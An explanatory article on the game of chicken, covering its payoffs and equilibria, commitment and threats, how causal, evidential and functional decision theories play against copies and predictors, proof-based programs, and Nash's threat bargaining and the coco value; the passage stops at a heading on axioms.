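# The Game of Chicken as a Test of Commitment, Threats and Choosing a Policy in Advance

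## The game of chicken and the ideas needed to analyse it

Chicken is a two-player game in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers head for each other on a narrow road, and each can go straight or swerve. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to study contests between two animals over a resource, in which each can fight or give way.

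The game is a hard test for theories of rational choice because always yielding and never yielding both lead to bad outcomes. Other drivers will go straight at anyone they expect to yield, and two drivers who never yield will crash. One proposed remedy is for an agent to choose in advance what it will do in every situation it might meet. Theorists disagree about what such an agent should do if bargaining with the other driver fails.

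The name comes from a dare among young drivers, in which the one who swerves is the "chicken", or coward. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959), the philosopher Bertrand Russell likened the dare to the nuclear policy that the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles called brinkmanship, in which a government lets a confrontation run towards disaster in the hope that the other side backs down. More recently, *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2018) cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who objected to the comparison because the two superpowers had not behaved "like reckless teenagers".

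### The payoffs

The drivers are Ana and Ben. Each cell in the table below gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second. The payoffs measure how strongly each driver prefers one outcome to another, on a scale that lets us average them, weighted by probability, when the outcome is uncertain.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ana goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

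The two payoffs add up to 0 in every cell except the crash, where the drivers together lose 20. So unless they crash, whatever one driver gains, the other loses.

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or defect. In Zagare's comparison, players in both games most prefer to defect while the other cooperates, and next prefer mutual cooperation. The games differ in which outcome is worst. In the prisoner's dilemma it is cooperating while the other defects, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. In chicken it is mutual defection, when both players go straight and crash, so each player's best move depends on the other's. If Ben goes straight, Ana loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight, so she should swerve. If Ben swerves, she should go straight.

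### Three equilibria and a coin toss

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict* that the concept matters because, if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by proving it wrong.

Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver chooses at random. In one, Ana goes straight and Ben swerves; in the other, Ben goes straight and Ana swerves. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because if both swerve, either driver could gain 1 by going straight, and if both go straight and crash, either could gain 9 by swerving.

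The remaining equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that Ben goes straight. Ana's expected payoffs are:

- going straight: −10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*
- swerving: −1*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = −*p*

Ana will leave the choice to chance only if going straight and swerving have the same expected payoff. This means 1 − 11*p* = −*p*, so Ben must go straight with probability *p* = 1/10. The same calculation for Ben shows that Ana must also go straight with probability 1/10. They crash with probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, and each driver's expected payoff is −*p* = −0.1. This loss comes entirely from the crash, because each driver is as likely to win outright as to back down alone, and those two payoffs cancel.

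In the mixed equilibrium, Ben's probability of going straight has to keep Ana indifferent, so it depends on her payoffs and not on his. If Ana lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, Ben would go straight only one time in a hundred. The driver with more to fear would therefore face an opponent who swerves more often, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Zagare, drawing on the game theorist Barry O'Neill, concludes that the mixed equilibrium fails as a guide to how to play.

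The payoffs don't determine which of the three equilibria the drivers will reach, but something outside the payoffs may. Myerson uses a similar game in which two people can each claim the same asset. A lone claimant gets it, and both suffer a loss if both claim. A shared understanding of who owns the asset is enough to make one person claim and the other defer, even if neither cares about justice. A local custom that cars going uphill have the right of way would settle chicken in the same way.

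If no custom settles who should swerve, the drivers can toss a coin, with Ben swerving on heads and Ana on tails. Each driver's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Once the coin has landed, neither driver gains by disobeying it if the other obeys. The loser of the toss would get −10 instead of −1 by going straight, and the winner would get 0 instead of +1 by swerving. This is a correlated equilibrium, an idea the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, the players base their moves on a shared random signal, and no one gains by departing from it while the others follow it. The coin toss gives each driver an expected payoff 0.1 higher than the mixed equilibrium does, because it never produces a crash. Mutual swerving also gives each driver 0, but it is unstable because either driver could get +1 by going straight instead.

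The drivers still have to agree to toss the coin. Ana has no reason to accept an even chance of winning if she can arrange to win for certain.

### Commitment and threats

Suppose Ana moves first and Ben sees her move before he chooses. If she has gone straight, he gets −1 by swerving or −10 by going straight, so he swerves. Ana foresees this, so she goes straight and wins. Zagare shows that moving first gives this advantage in chicken but no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who doesn't have the first move can get the same advantage by making a commitment, which is a step that fixes the player's later move and that the other player can learn about.

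The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). His central claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He had come to the idea in graduate school, and he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he then saw it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The essay's main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he has little reason to believe a bare refusal to pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He would now really refuse to pay it, so the seller can take $16,000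 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller can defeat this tactic by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

On the road, a driver does the equivalent by speeding up until he can no longer stop. Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. The driver who commits leaves the other driver with the last chance to prevent a crash, and the other driver must then take it.

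In the usual textbook version, one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, uses this to show how a commitment changes the equilibrium. Once Ana has thrown away her wheel, she can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the payoff table. Ben then gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight, so he swerves and Ana gets +1. Before, the game had three equilibria, worth +1, −1 and −0.1 to her, and she had no way to choose among them. Losing the option to swerve helps her because it was of little use to her, and the possibility that she might take it gave Ben a reason to go straight.

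Ana's commitment works only if Ben sees the wheel leave the car. Suppose he misses it and goes on swerving nine times in ten, as in the mixed equilibrium. Ana's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, the same as before. If he instead expects her to swerve, he goes straight and they crash. Ben must also still have a steering wheel of his own, so the economist John Kay overstates the case when he calls the driver without a wheel a certain winner. Schelling imagined negotiators who bind themselves by signed letter. If both sign before either letter arrives, they hold incompatible positions and there is no deal. Similarly, if both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash and get −10 each.

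Unlike a commitment, a threat is conditional and can be made without a device to enforce it. It is a declared intention to do something harmful to both sides unless the other gives way, such as "I will go straight unless you agree to swerve." As Schelling put it, the person who makes such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. The threat works only if the other side believes it, and if it works, nobody has to carry it out. The threatener therefore looks for a commitment to back it, for instance by staking a reputation on going through with it. The other side can try to protect itself by committing first or by being out of reach of messages, but it must do so before the threatener is committed, because doing so afterwards only makes the damage certain.

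Zagare cites statistical studies of many international disputes that cast doubt on the practical value of the bargaining tactics Schelling later recommended to governments. He also finds a contradiction in Schelling's account of nuclear deterrence, in which each superpower is rational enough to be deterred but irrational enough to retaliate. This objection applies to bare threats, but much less to throwing away the steering wheel, because a driver who cannot steer has no irrational choice left to make.

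### Policies and the breakdown of bargaining

A policy is a complete plan that says what an agent will do in every situation it might observe. Game theorists usually call this a strategy, and Myerson traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1928 that any game can be reduced to a single simultaneous choice of such plans. When Ana moves first and Ben watches, she has two policies and he has four:

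| Ben's policy | Result if Ana swerves | Result if Ana goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve regardless | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Go straight regardless | −1, +1 | −10, −10 |
| Do the same as Ana | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Do the opposite of Ana | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Ben's best reply to either move is to do the opposite of Ana, but if that is his policy, she goes straight and wins. In the second row, Ben's policy is to go straight regardless. If Ana knows this, her best move is to swerve, and Ben gets +1 although he moved second. Neither could gain by changing policy alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Many game theorists reject it because it depends on what Ben would do if Ana went straight, which never happens in this equilibrium. They require a plan to be rational at every point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach, and once Ana has gone straight, Ben would do better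 to swerve. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect.

Bargaining raises the same difficulty. Suppose Ana and Ben can talk by radio before they set off, and Ana proposes the coin toss. Her policy is to obey the coin if Ben agrees to it and to go straight if he does not. Breakdown means the talks end without agreement, and a player's fallback is what that player then does. Ana's fallback is to go straight. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs when both players carry out their fallbacks. If Ben's fallback is to swerve, the disagreement point is +1 for Ana and −1 for him, so Ana would do worse on average with the coin toss she proposed. If his fallback is also to go straight, the disagreement point is −10 each, and the coin toss would leave each of them 10 better off on average. So what each driver can reasonably ask for depends on both drivers' fallbacks.

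Standard introductions do not settle which fallbacks to assume. Georgiou (2015) writes in *Elements of Game Theory* that a player should bargain only if an agreement could bring them at least as much as their best equilibrium without one. In chicken, each driver's best equilibrium is worth +1 to that driver, but no outcome gives +1 to both, so the rule, taken literally, would leave them nothing to bargain over.

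The main theories of rational choice disagree about what a driver in chicken should do after a breakdown, or against someone who can foresee her policy. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, and treats anything the act cannot influence, such as a prediction someone has already made, as fixed. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. An act can be good news without causing the good result, for instance when it is a sign of what a similar person is about to do.

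An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output that is best given that every copy or prediction of its decision procedure gives the same output. If Ben predicts Ana's move by simulating her reasoning, and Ana follows FDT, she treats the simulation and her own decision as one choice. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even if it has since learned that another act would be better for it. An updateful agent instead does what looks best given what it has observed.

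## What each decision theory does in chicken

CDT, EDT and FDT give the same recommendation for playing chicken against a stranger, but their recommendations differ when the other driver is a copy of Ana or can predict what she will do.

### A stranger who moves at the same time

Suppose Ana has never met Ben, neither sees the other's move before choosing, and Ben goes straight with probability *p*. As in the calculation of the mixed equilibrium, going straight is worth 1 − 11*p* to Ana and swerving is worth −*p*, so going straight is better only if *p* is below 1/10. At *p* = 0.05, going straight is worth 0.45 and swerving is worth −0.05. At *p* = 0.2, going straight is worth −1.2 and swerving is worth −0.2.

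A CDT agent uses this calculation because her move cannot influence Ben's. An EDT agent would use different numbers if her move were evidence of Ben's, but Ben is a stranger, so she has no reason to think it is. FDT also gives the same answer. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that FDT and CDT agree whenever the agent's act is the only thing in the problem that depends on her decision procedure.

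### An exact copy

Now suppose the other driver is an exact copy of Ana, with the same beliefs and way of reasoning, and that both drivers know this. They will make the same move, so either both swerve and get 0, or both go straight and get −10.

Under EDT, Ana chooses the move that would be better news. If she learned her own move, she would also learn that her copy was making the same one. She would therefore expect −10 from going straight and 0 from swerving, so she swerves.

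FDT leads to the same move by a different argument, because it treats the two drivers' decisions as one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares agents who reason alike to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum. The paper calls this relation subjunctive dependence. In chicken, if Ana's reasoning ends in "go straight", her copy's reasoning does too and they crash, so she concludes that she should swerve.

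In *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) reach a similar result without FDT. They argue that players who know that they are equally rational and in the same position should expect to choose the same strategy, including the same probabilities if they randomise. Let *q* be the probability with which each driver goes straight. Under the standard payoffs, the expected gain from going straight alone cancels the expected loss from swerving alone, so each driver expects −10*q*², which is highest when *q* is 0. If going straight alone were worth +3 instead of +1, each driver would expect 2*q* − 12*q*², and the best shared strategy would be to go straight one time in twelve.

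The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that earlier arguments of this kind consider only the outcomes in which both players make the same move, and so turn a game between two people into a collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that players who randomise can still end up making different moves. This doesn't help much with the standard payoffs, where the best *q* is 0 and so neither player randomises. But Binmore's objection is weaker when the opponent is an exact copy than when the opponent is merely rational, because the set-up then guarantees that the two will reason alike.

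### Why CDT has no stable answer against a copy

Ana expects her copy to make the same move she does, but under CDT she treats that move as something she cannot influence. She therefore has a reason to switch, whichever move she expects to make. If she expects both of them to swerve, she could get +1 instead of 0 by going straight. If she expects both of them to go straight, she could get −1 instead of −10 by swerving.

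In *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz ran into this difficulty with a related game between perfect duplicates. Each gets 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. Since duplicates must choose alike, option 2 seemed to him plainly better, but he could not see how to derive that from CDT.

The best-known problem of this type is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man will die tomorrow if he is in the city listed in Death's appointment book, which is based on reliable predictions of where he will be. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) treats such a choice as a process that takes time. The man's leaning towards one city is evidence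 of what the book lists, so he revises his beliefs and compares the cities again, until neither looks better.

An online simulator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), implements a version of this process that follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At each step the agent works out how much better each option is than her present state of indecision, and shifts some probability towards the options that are better. For Ana, let *p* be the probability that she will go straight. It is also her probability that her copy will. Her present state is then worth

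*p*(1 − 11*p*) + (1 − *p*)(−*p*) = −10*p*².

If an option is better than her present state by an amount *c*, its probability changes from *P* to (*kP* + *c*)/(*k* + *c*), where the constant *k* sets how slowly she changes her mind. Suppose *k* is 10 and Ana starts out certain that she will swerve. Going straight is better than her present state by 1, so *p*, her probability of going straight, rises from 0 to 1/11, or about 0.091, then to 0.098 and 0.0997. If she starts from an even chance instead, swerving looks better, and *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.417, then 0.368, then 0.335, and on towards 0.1. At *p* = 1/10 both moves are worth −0.1, so she has no reason to change her mind again.

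A test called self-ratification picks out the same point. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an act as passing if it still has the best expected effects once the agent accounts for the evidence that she is performing it. Swerving and going straight both fail against a copy. Randomising with a 1/10 chance of going straight passes, because the two moves are then equally good.

The figure of −0.1 depends on the two drivers randomising independently. A commenter on Schwarz's puzzle pointed out that perfect duplicates in a deterministic world would get the same result from their coin flips. Ana and her copy would then both swerve nine times in ten and crash one time in ten, for an average of −1. Armendt's account doesn't require them to randomise. It leaves Ana with a tie, which she can break however she likes, and if her copy breaks it the same way, they get either 0 or −10.

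Critics of CDT see such cases as counterexamples. The philosopher Andy Egan argued that the theory can endorse an act that the agent confidently expects to make things worse. If Ana begins sure that she will swerve, CDT favours going straight, and against a copy that means a crash. Armendt replies that CDT favours going straight only given her initial beliefs. Once she leans towards going straight, she should expect her copy to do the same, and CDT then favours swerving. His reply shows that CDT does not require a crash, although going straight is still one of the two tied options when she stops deliberating.

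EDT and FDT both avoid the problem, but they sometimes count different correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion neither computes nor predicts her decision. Some versions of EDT avoid this result, for instance by adding a ratification test. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which defends FDT, argues that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to the decision, while CDT treats relevant ones as spurious.

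### A predictor who moves first

Suppose instead that Ben is a predictor, a player who foresees Ana's policy and chooses the best response to it. He moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. She has four possible policies:

| Ana's policy | Predictor's best response | Payoffs (Ana, predictor) |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve regardless | Go straight | −1, +1 |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | Go straight | −1, +1 |
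| Do the same as the predictor | Swerve | 0, 0 |
| Go straight regardless | Swerve | +1, −1 |

An updateful agent does the opposite of whatever she sees the predictor do. Once Ana has seen him go straight, she can get −1 by swerving or −10 by crashing, so she swerves. She does this under both CDT and EDT, because she already knows his move and her own gives her no further evidence about it. The predictor foresees that she will swerve, so he goes straight, and she gets −1.

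An updateless agent follows the best of the four policies and goes straight whatever the predictor does. The predictor swerves and she gets +1. Under this policy she would crash into a driver who was already going straight, but an accurate predictor never puts her in that position. Moving first won the game for Ana when Ben could only watch and respond, but it doesn't help the predictor, because his move is itself a response to the agent's policy.

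The result depends on how good the predictor is. Suppose he is right with probability *a* about what Ana would do on seeing him go straight. If her policy is to go straight regardless, she gets +1 when he is right and crashes when he is wrong, for an average of 11*a* − 10. If her policy is to do the opposite of him, she gets −1 when he is right and +1 when he is wrong, for an average of 1 − 2*a*. Going straight regardless is better only if *a* is above 11/13, or about 85%. At 99%, going straight regardless averages 0.89 and doing the opposite averages −0.98. An updateless agent will therefore also swerve if she sees him go straight and he is a poor predictor, or if she thinks it likely enough that she faces a stubborn opponent, who goes straight whatever her policy is.

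The set-up is consistent only if the forecast is defined carefully. Suppose the predictor simply forecast Ana's move, going straight if he expected her to swerve and swerving if he expected her to go straight. If her policy was to copy his move, every forecast he made would be false. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this kind of paradox by making predictions depend on the agent's decision rule, not on the act itself. In chicken, the predictor forecasts what Ana would do if she saw him going straight, and that forecast can be correct whichever of the four policies she has.

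### Two differences between the theories

MacDermott and colleagues use diagrams to separate the features of a decision theory that matter in these two games. In an ordinary causal graph, points stand for things such as Ana's move, Ben's move and her payoff, and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised causal graph adds a point for the rule that governs each of these things. Ana's policy is then a separate point from her move, and an arrow can run from her policy to the predictor's forecast.

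Each theory calculates the expected payoff E[*U*] in a different way:

- EDT: E[*U* | move, observations]
- CDT: E[*U* | do(move), observations]
- FDT: E[*U* | do(policy)]

The bar means "given". The "do" means that the agent imagines setting her move or policy from outside, which changes its effects but not its causes. EDT has no "do", so Ana's move can count as evidence about anything correlated with it. FDT leaves out the observations, which makes it updateless. It also uses a graph of logical dependence, in which a change to Ana's policy changes the policy of every copy of her.

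The theories therefore differ in which kind of dependence they count and in whether they take account of what the agent has observed. Combining three kinds of dependence with updateful and updateless versions gives six theories. Two of the less familiar combinations show that these differences are separate. An agent who follows updateless CDT beats the predictor, because her policy existed before his forecast and physically caused it. She does no better than an ordinary CDT agent against a copy, because her policy does not physically cause the copy's policy. An agent who follows updateful FDT swerves against a copy and gets 0, but she gets only −1 against the predictor.

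So chicken against a copy tests which kind of dependence a decision theory counts, while chicken against the predictor tests whether the theory updates. MacDermott and colleagues state as a general result that being updateless makes no difference when an agent plays its copy in any game where each player makes one decision without observing anything. The players in such a game have nothing to update on.

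They also identify a drawback of FDT. An EDT agent can learn what she needs to know by watching what happens to people like her, and a CDT agent can learn it from a randomised experiment. No one has a comparable method for finding out what logically depends on an agent's decision procedure. The answer is obvious for an exact copy of the agent, but nobody can yet work it out for a driver who reasons similarly.

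### Costless commitment

A CDT agent who knew she was about to meet the predictor would want to throw away her steering wheel. Doing so before he made his forecast would raise her payoff from −1 to +1, so she would give up as much as 2 for the chance. An FDT agent gets the +1 with the wheel still in place. Topper calls this costless commitment. The agent makes the choices she would have wanted to bind herself to, needing neither a device nor an opportunity to commit beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that FDT agents need no binding precommitments.

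MacDermott and colleagues calculate the advantage in a related problem. An agent sees two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected her to leave the $1,000 behind if she saw both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes when they see both full, so they average $11,000. If they could bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000, they would average $990,010. An agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act also averages $990,010.

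Topper tested FDT against CDT on this problem in a simulated population where agents that won more left more descendants. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents soon took over. They also quickly came to dominate in three of six further runs, which used random prizes and accuracies between 50% and 100%. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but unlike the other driver in chicken, its predictor is a fixed part of the environment with no payoff of its own.

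An FDT agent's policy helps her only to the extent that Ben can predict it, just as throwing out the steering wheel was useless if he didn't see it. Topper accepts that the advantage is a matter of degree. Other agents can also gain it. As DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a CDT agent could commit to the same policy. She would need a chance to do so before Ben makes his prediction, whereas an FDT agent would not.

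### Programs that read each other's source code

Computer programs could predict each other by reading each other's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that do this and then act on what they can prove about their opponents. They built programs that cooperate with each other even if their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. A forum post, *Modal Chicken*, was an attempt to extend the method to chicken.

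No program can swerve exactly when its opponent goes straight, because against a copy of itself it would have to swerve if and only if it went straight. The post therefore defines CarefulBot, which swerves if it can prove that its opponent goes straight, and otherwise goes straight. It beats a program that always swerves, and it swerves against one that always goes straight.

*Modal Chicken* also offered a proof that CarefulBot swerves against itself, but a commenter found that the proof was wrong. If two copies of CarefulBot each proved that the other was going straight, both would swerve, and both would have proved something false. A sound proof system cannot prove falsehoods, so neither copy finds such a proof, and both go straight and crash.

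Commenters suggested reversing the default, so that the program swerves unless it can prove that its opponent swerves. By the same reasoning, two copies of this version find no proof, so both swerve and get 0 each, as two EDT or FDT agents would.

The contest changes if one program uses a stronger proof system, which takes as an axiom that the weaker system is consistent. One commenter argued that the stronger program then wins, though he came to doubt his own proof. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, completes the proof. It says that if a system can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true", it can also prove X.

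Suppose Ana's program has the stronger system and Ben's has the weaker one, and let X be "Ben's program swerves". If Ana's system proves X, her program goes straight, and Ben's system can prove that it does by checking her system's proof. Because Ben's system is consistent, it cannot also prove that her program swerves, so his program falls back on its default and swerves. Ana's system can prove every step of this argument because it assumes that Ben's system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X, so her program goes straight and gets +1.

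CarefulBot's original default reverses the result. The program with the stronger system proves that the weaker one will go straight, so it swerves and gets −1. Being better at prediction is an advantage if programs swerve when in doubt, but a disadvantage if they go straight. The predictor who played Ana had the same disadvantage. He swerved because he knew that she would go straight.

The post also included AstuteBot, a program meant to go straight against CarefulBot and swerve against itself. A commenter pointed out that its formal definition did not match the author's verbal description, so its behaviour remains unproved.

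### Two updateless agents

MacDermott and colleagues tabulated how the six theories behave in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin and in the problem with the transparent boxes. The same calculations give these results for chicken:

| Theory | Stranger | Exact copy | Predictor who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Straight if *p* < 1/10 | No stable move; 1/10 mixture, −0.1 | Swerves, −1 |
| EDT | Straight if *p* < 1/10 | Swerves, 0 | Swerves, −1 |
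| Updateful FDT | Straight if *p* < 1/10 | Swerves, 0 | Swerves, −1 |
| Updateless CDT | Straight if *p* < 1/10 | No stable move; 1/10 mixture, −0.1 | Goes straight, +1 |
| Updateless EDT | Straight if *p* < 1/10 | Swerves, 0 | Goes straight, +1 |
| FDT | Straight if *p* < 1/10 | Swerves, 0 | Goes straight, +1 |

None of these theories settles what happens when Ana and Ben are both updateless, can predict each other, and are not copies. Ana beat the predictor because he adapted to her policy while she did not adapt to his. Here each driver wants to be the one who does not adapt. If Ana goes straight regardless and Ben adapts, she gets +1 and he gets −1. If both go straight regardless, they crash and get −10 each. Choosing policies has the same payoffs as the original game, and each driver may rush to commit to a policy before learning the other's. Some writers call this a commitment race.

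If Ben were an exact copy of Ana, she could reason that he would choose whatever policy she chose. But he may have started from different beliefs or have a different idea of which outcomes are fair. DiGiovanni argues that an FDT agent has no particular reason to think that everyone it bargains with will choose the fair policy just because it does. To apply FDT, Ana would have to know how much Ben's policy depends on hers, and no one yet knows how to find that out.

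## The view that the strongest threat sets the terms of the bargain

The mathematician John Nash studied a similar two-player contest decades before these decision theories left it unresolved. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) considered two people whose interests partly conflict, who can talk, and whose agreements will be enforced. He wanted to know what they would agree to if each could threaten the other first. In his theory, they always reach a deal and never carry out their threats, but the threats determine the terms.

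### Choosing a fallback for its effect on the bargain

Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining took the disagreement point as given. The two players consider the agreements that both prefer to that point and choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains. Suppose Ana and Ben will crash if they fail to agree, which gives them −10 each. Their payoffs add up to 0 in every other cell, so any agreement that avoids the crash gives some amount *x* to Ana and −*x* to Ben. Their gains are 10 + *x* and 10 − *x*. The product is 100 − *x*², which is largest when *x* is 0, so they agree on something worth 0 to each, such as a coin toss.

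In the 1953 theory, the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe it as a game with two stages:

1. Each player independently chooses a threat, which may be a random mixture of moves. A threat here is a fallback that the player cannot later change.
2. The players get the payoffs that Nash's 1950 rule gives them, starting from the disagreement point that their threats produce.

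The table below shows the bargain that Ana and Ben would reach from each pair of fallbacks:

| | Ben's fallback is to swerve | Ben's fallback is to go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's fallback is to swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ana's fallback is to go straight** | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the original payoff table with one change. If both drivers' fallback is to go straight, they now get 0 each instead of −10, because both gain by agreeing not to crash. The other cells stay the same because no agreement could improve on them for one driver without making the other worse off. With this change, going straight is the better fallback whatever the other driver chooses. It gives Ana 0 instead of −1 if Ben's fallback is to go straight, and +1 instead of 0 if his fallback is to swerve. The same is true for Ben, so both choose it. The disagreement point is therefore the crash, at (−10, −10), but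 the drivers agree not to crash and get 0 each.

If Ana's fallback is to swerve, Ben expects +1 without a deal and has no reason to offer her anything. Switching her fallback to going straight makes a breakdown 9 worse for her and 11 worse for him. Because the switch hurts him more than her, her payoff from the bargain rises from −1 to 0. She would choose swerving instead if she judged each fallback by her own payoff when it is used, since swerving is the better reply to a driver who goes straight.

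### The coco value

The calculation becomes simpler if the players can pay each other money. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give the reasoning. Let *s* be the largest total payoff in any cell of the table, and let the disagreement point be *d*₁ for Ana and *d*₂ for Ben. They play whatever produces *s* and use a payment to share the gain over the disagreement point equally. Ana then gets

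*d*₁ + ½(*s* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = ½*s* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂),

and Ben gets ½*s* − ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂). The fallbacks cannot change *s*, so they matter only through the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂. Ana wants this to be as large as possible and Ben wants it to be as small as possible.

Choosing fallbacks is therefore a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game has a single minmax value, an amount that one player can guarantee getting and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

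Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, built a general solution on this idea, the cooperative-competitive value or coco value. Let *A* stand for Ana's payoffs and *B* for Ben's. The Kalais split every game into two parts that add up to the original:

- In the team part, both players get (*A* + *B*)/2, so they want the same thing.
- In the competitive part, Ana gets (*A* − *B*)/2 and Ben gets (*B* − *A*)/2, so their interests are directly opposed.

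The coco value is the best result in the team part plus the minmax value of the competitive part:

- Ana's value = max (*A* + *B*)/2 + minmax (*A* − *B*)/2
- Ben's value = max (*A* + *B*)/2 − minmax (*A* − *B*)/2

The Kalais' example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where they earn $50 and $100. They would earn $240 in total if the first seller went to the airport instead, so the team part is worth $120 each. In the competitive part, both do best at the beach, and the first seller's minmax value is −$25, which is half the second seller's $50 lead. The coco value is therefore $95 for the first seller and $145 for the second. The first seller goes to the airport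 and earns $40, and the second pays him $55.

The same split for chicken looks like this:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Team part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ana swerves, Ben goes straight | −1, +1 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ana goes straight, Ben swerves | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Both go straight | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The harm from a crash counts only in the team part. In the competitive part, a crash has a payoff of 0 because it leaves neither driver ahead. Both drivers therefore do best there by going straight, and the minmax value is 0. The best result in the team part is also 0, so the coco value is (0, 0).

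The hot-dog sellers' fallbacks are what they would do if they never talked. In chicken, by contrast, the fallbacks lead to a crash, which is not an equilibrium of the original game.

### When the crash hurts one driver more

Suppose the crash costs Ana 10 and Ben only 9.5. In the competitive part, a crash now gives Ana (−10 + 9.5)/2 = −0.25. Going straight is still the better fallback for both drivers, since swerving against a driver who goes straight gives −1 there. The minmax value is −0.25, the team part is still worth 0, and the coco value is (−0.25, +0.25). The drivers could both swerve, with Ana paying Ben 0.25. Or, without money, they could use a weighted coin that lets Ben go straight five times in eight and Ana three times in eight.

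So the driver who is hurt less by a crash gets the better bargain, the reverse of what happens in the mixed equilibrium.

Ana's value falls by 0.5 for every unit by which a crash would hurt her more than it would hurt Ben, until the gap reaches 2 and her value is −1. Beyond that point, swerving is her better fallback, because threatening to crash would weaken her position more than his. Only the absolute size of the gap matters, so if a crash did 1,000 units of harm to Ben and 1,002 to Ana, she would lose as completely as if it did 10 to him and 12 to her. A difference of 0.2% would settle the bargain, although in most real disputes nobody could measure the damage that finely.

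A threat that would do more harm to the player who makes it is therefore worth less in the bargain. Kohlberg and Neyman show this with a game in which one player can spoil the result for both. If she plays her normal move, the payoffs are (1, 5) or (2, 4), depending on the other player. If she spoils the result, both get 0. The only equilibrium is (1, 5), because spoiling would lower her payoff from 1 to 0. But her power to spoil raises her share of the bargain, and the coco value is (3, 3). If spoiling leaves her with −1 instead of 0, the coco value becomes (2.5, 3.5).

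An older solution by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley gives (3.5, 2.5) in both versions of this game because it uses only what each side can guarantee for itself. In chicken, each driver can guarantee −1 by swerving, so the solution gives (0, 0) no matter how unequal the crash damage would be.

### Five axioms

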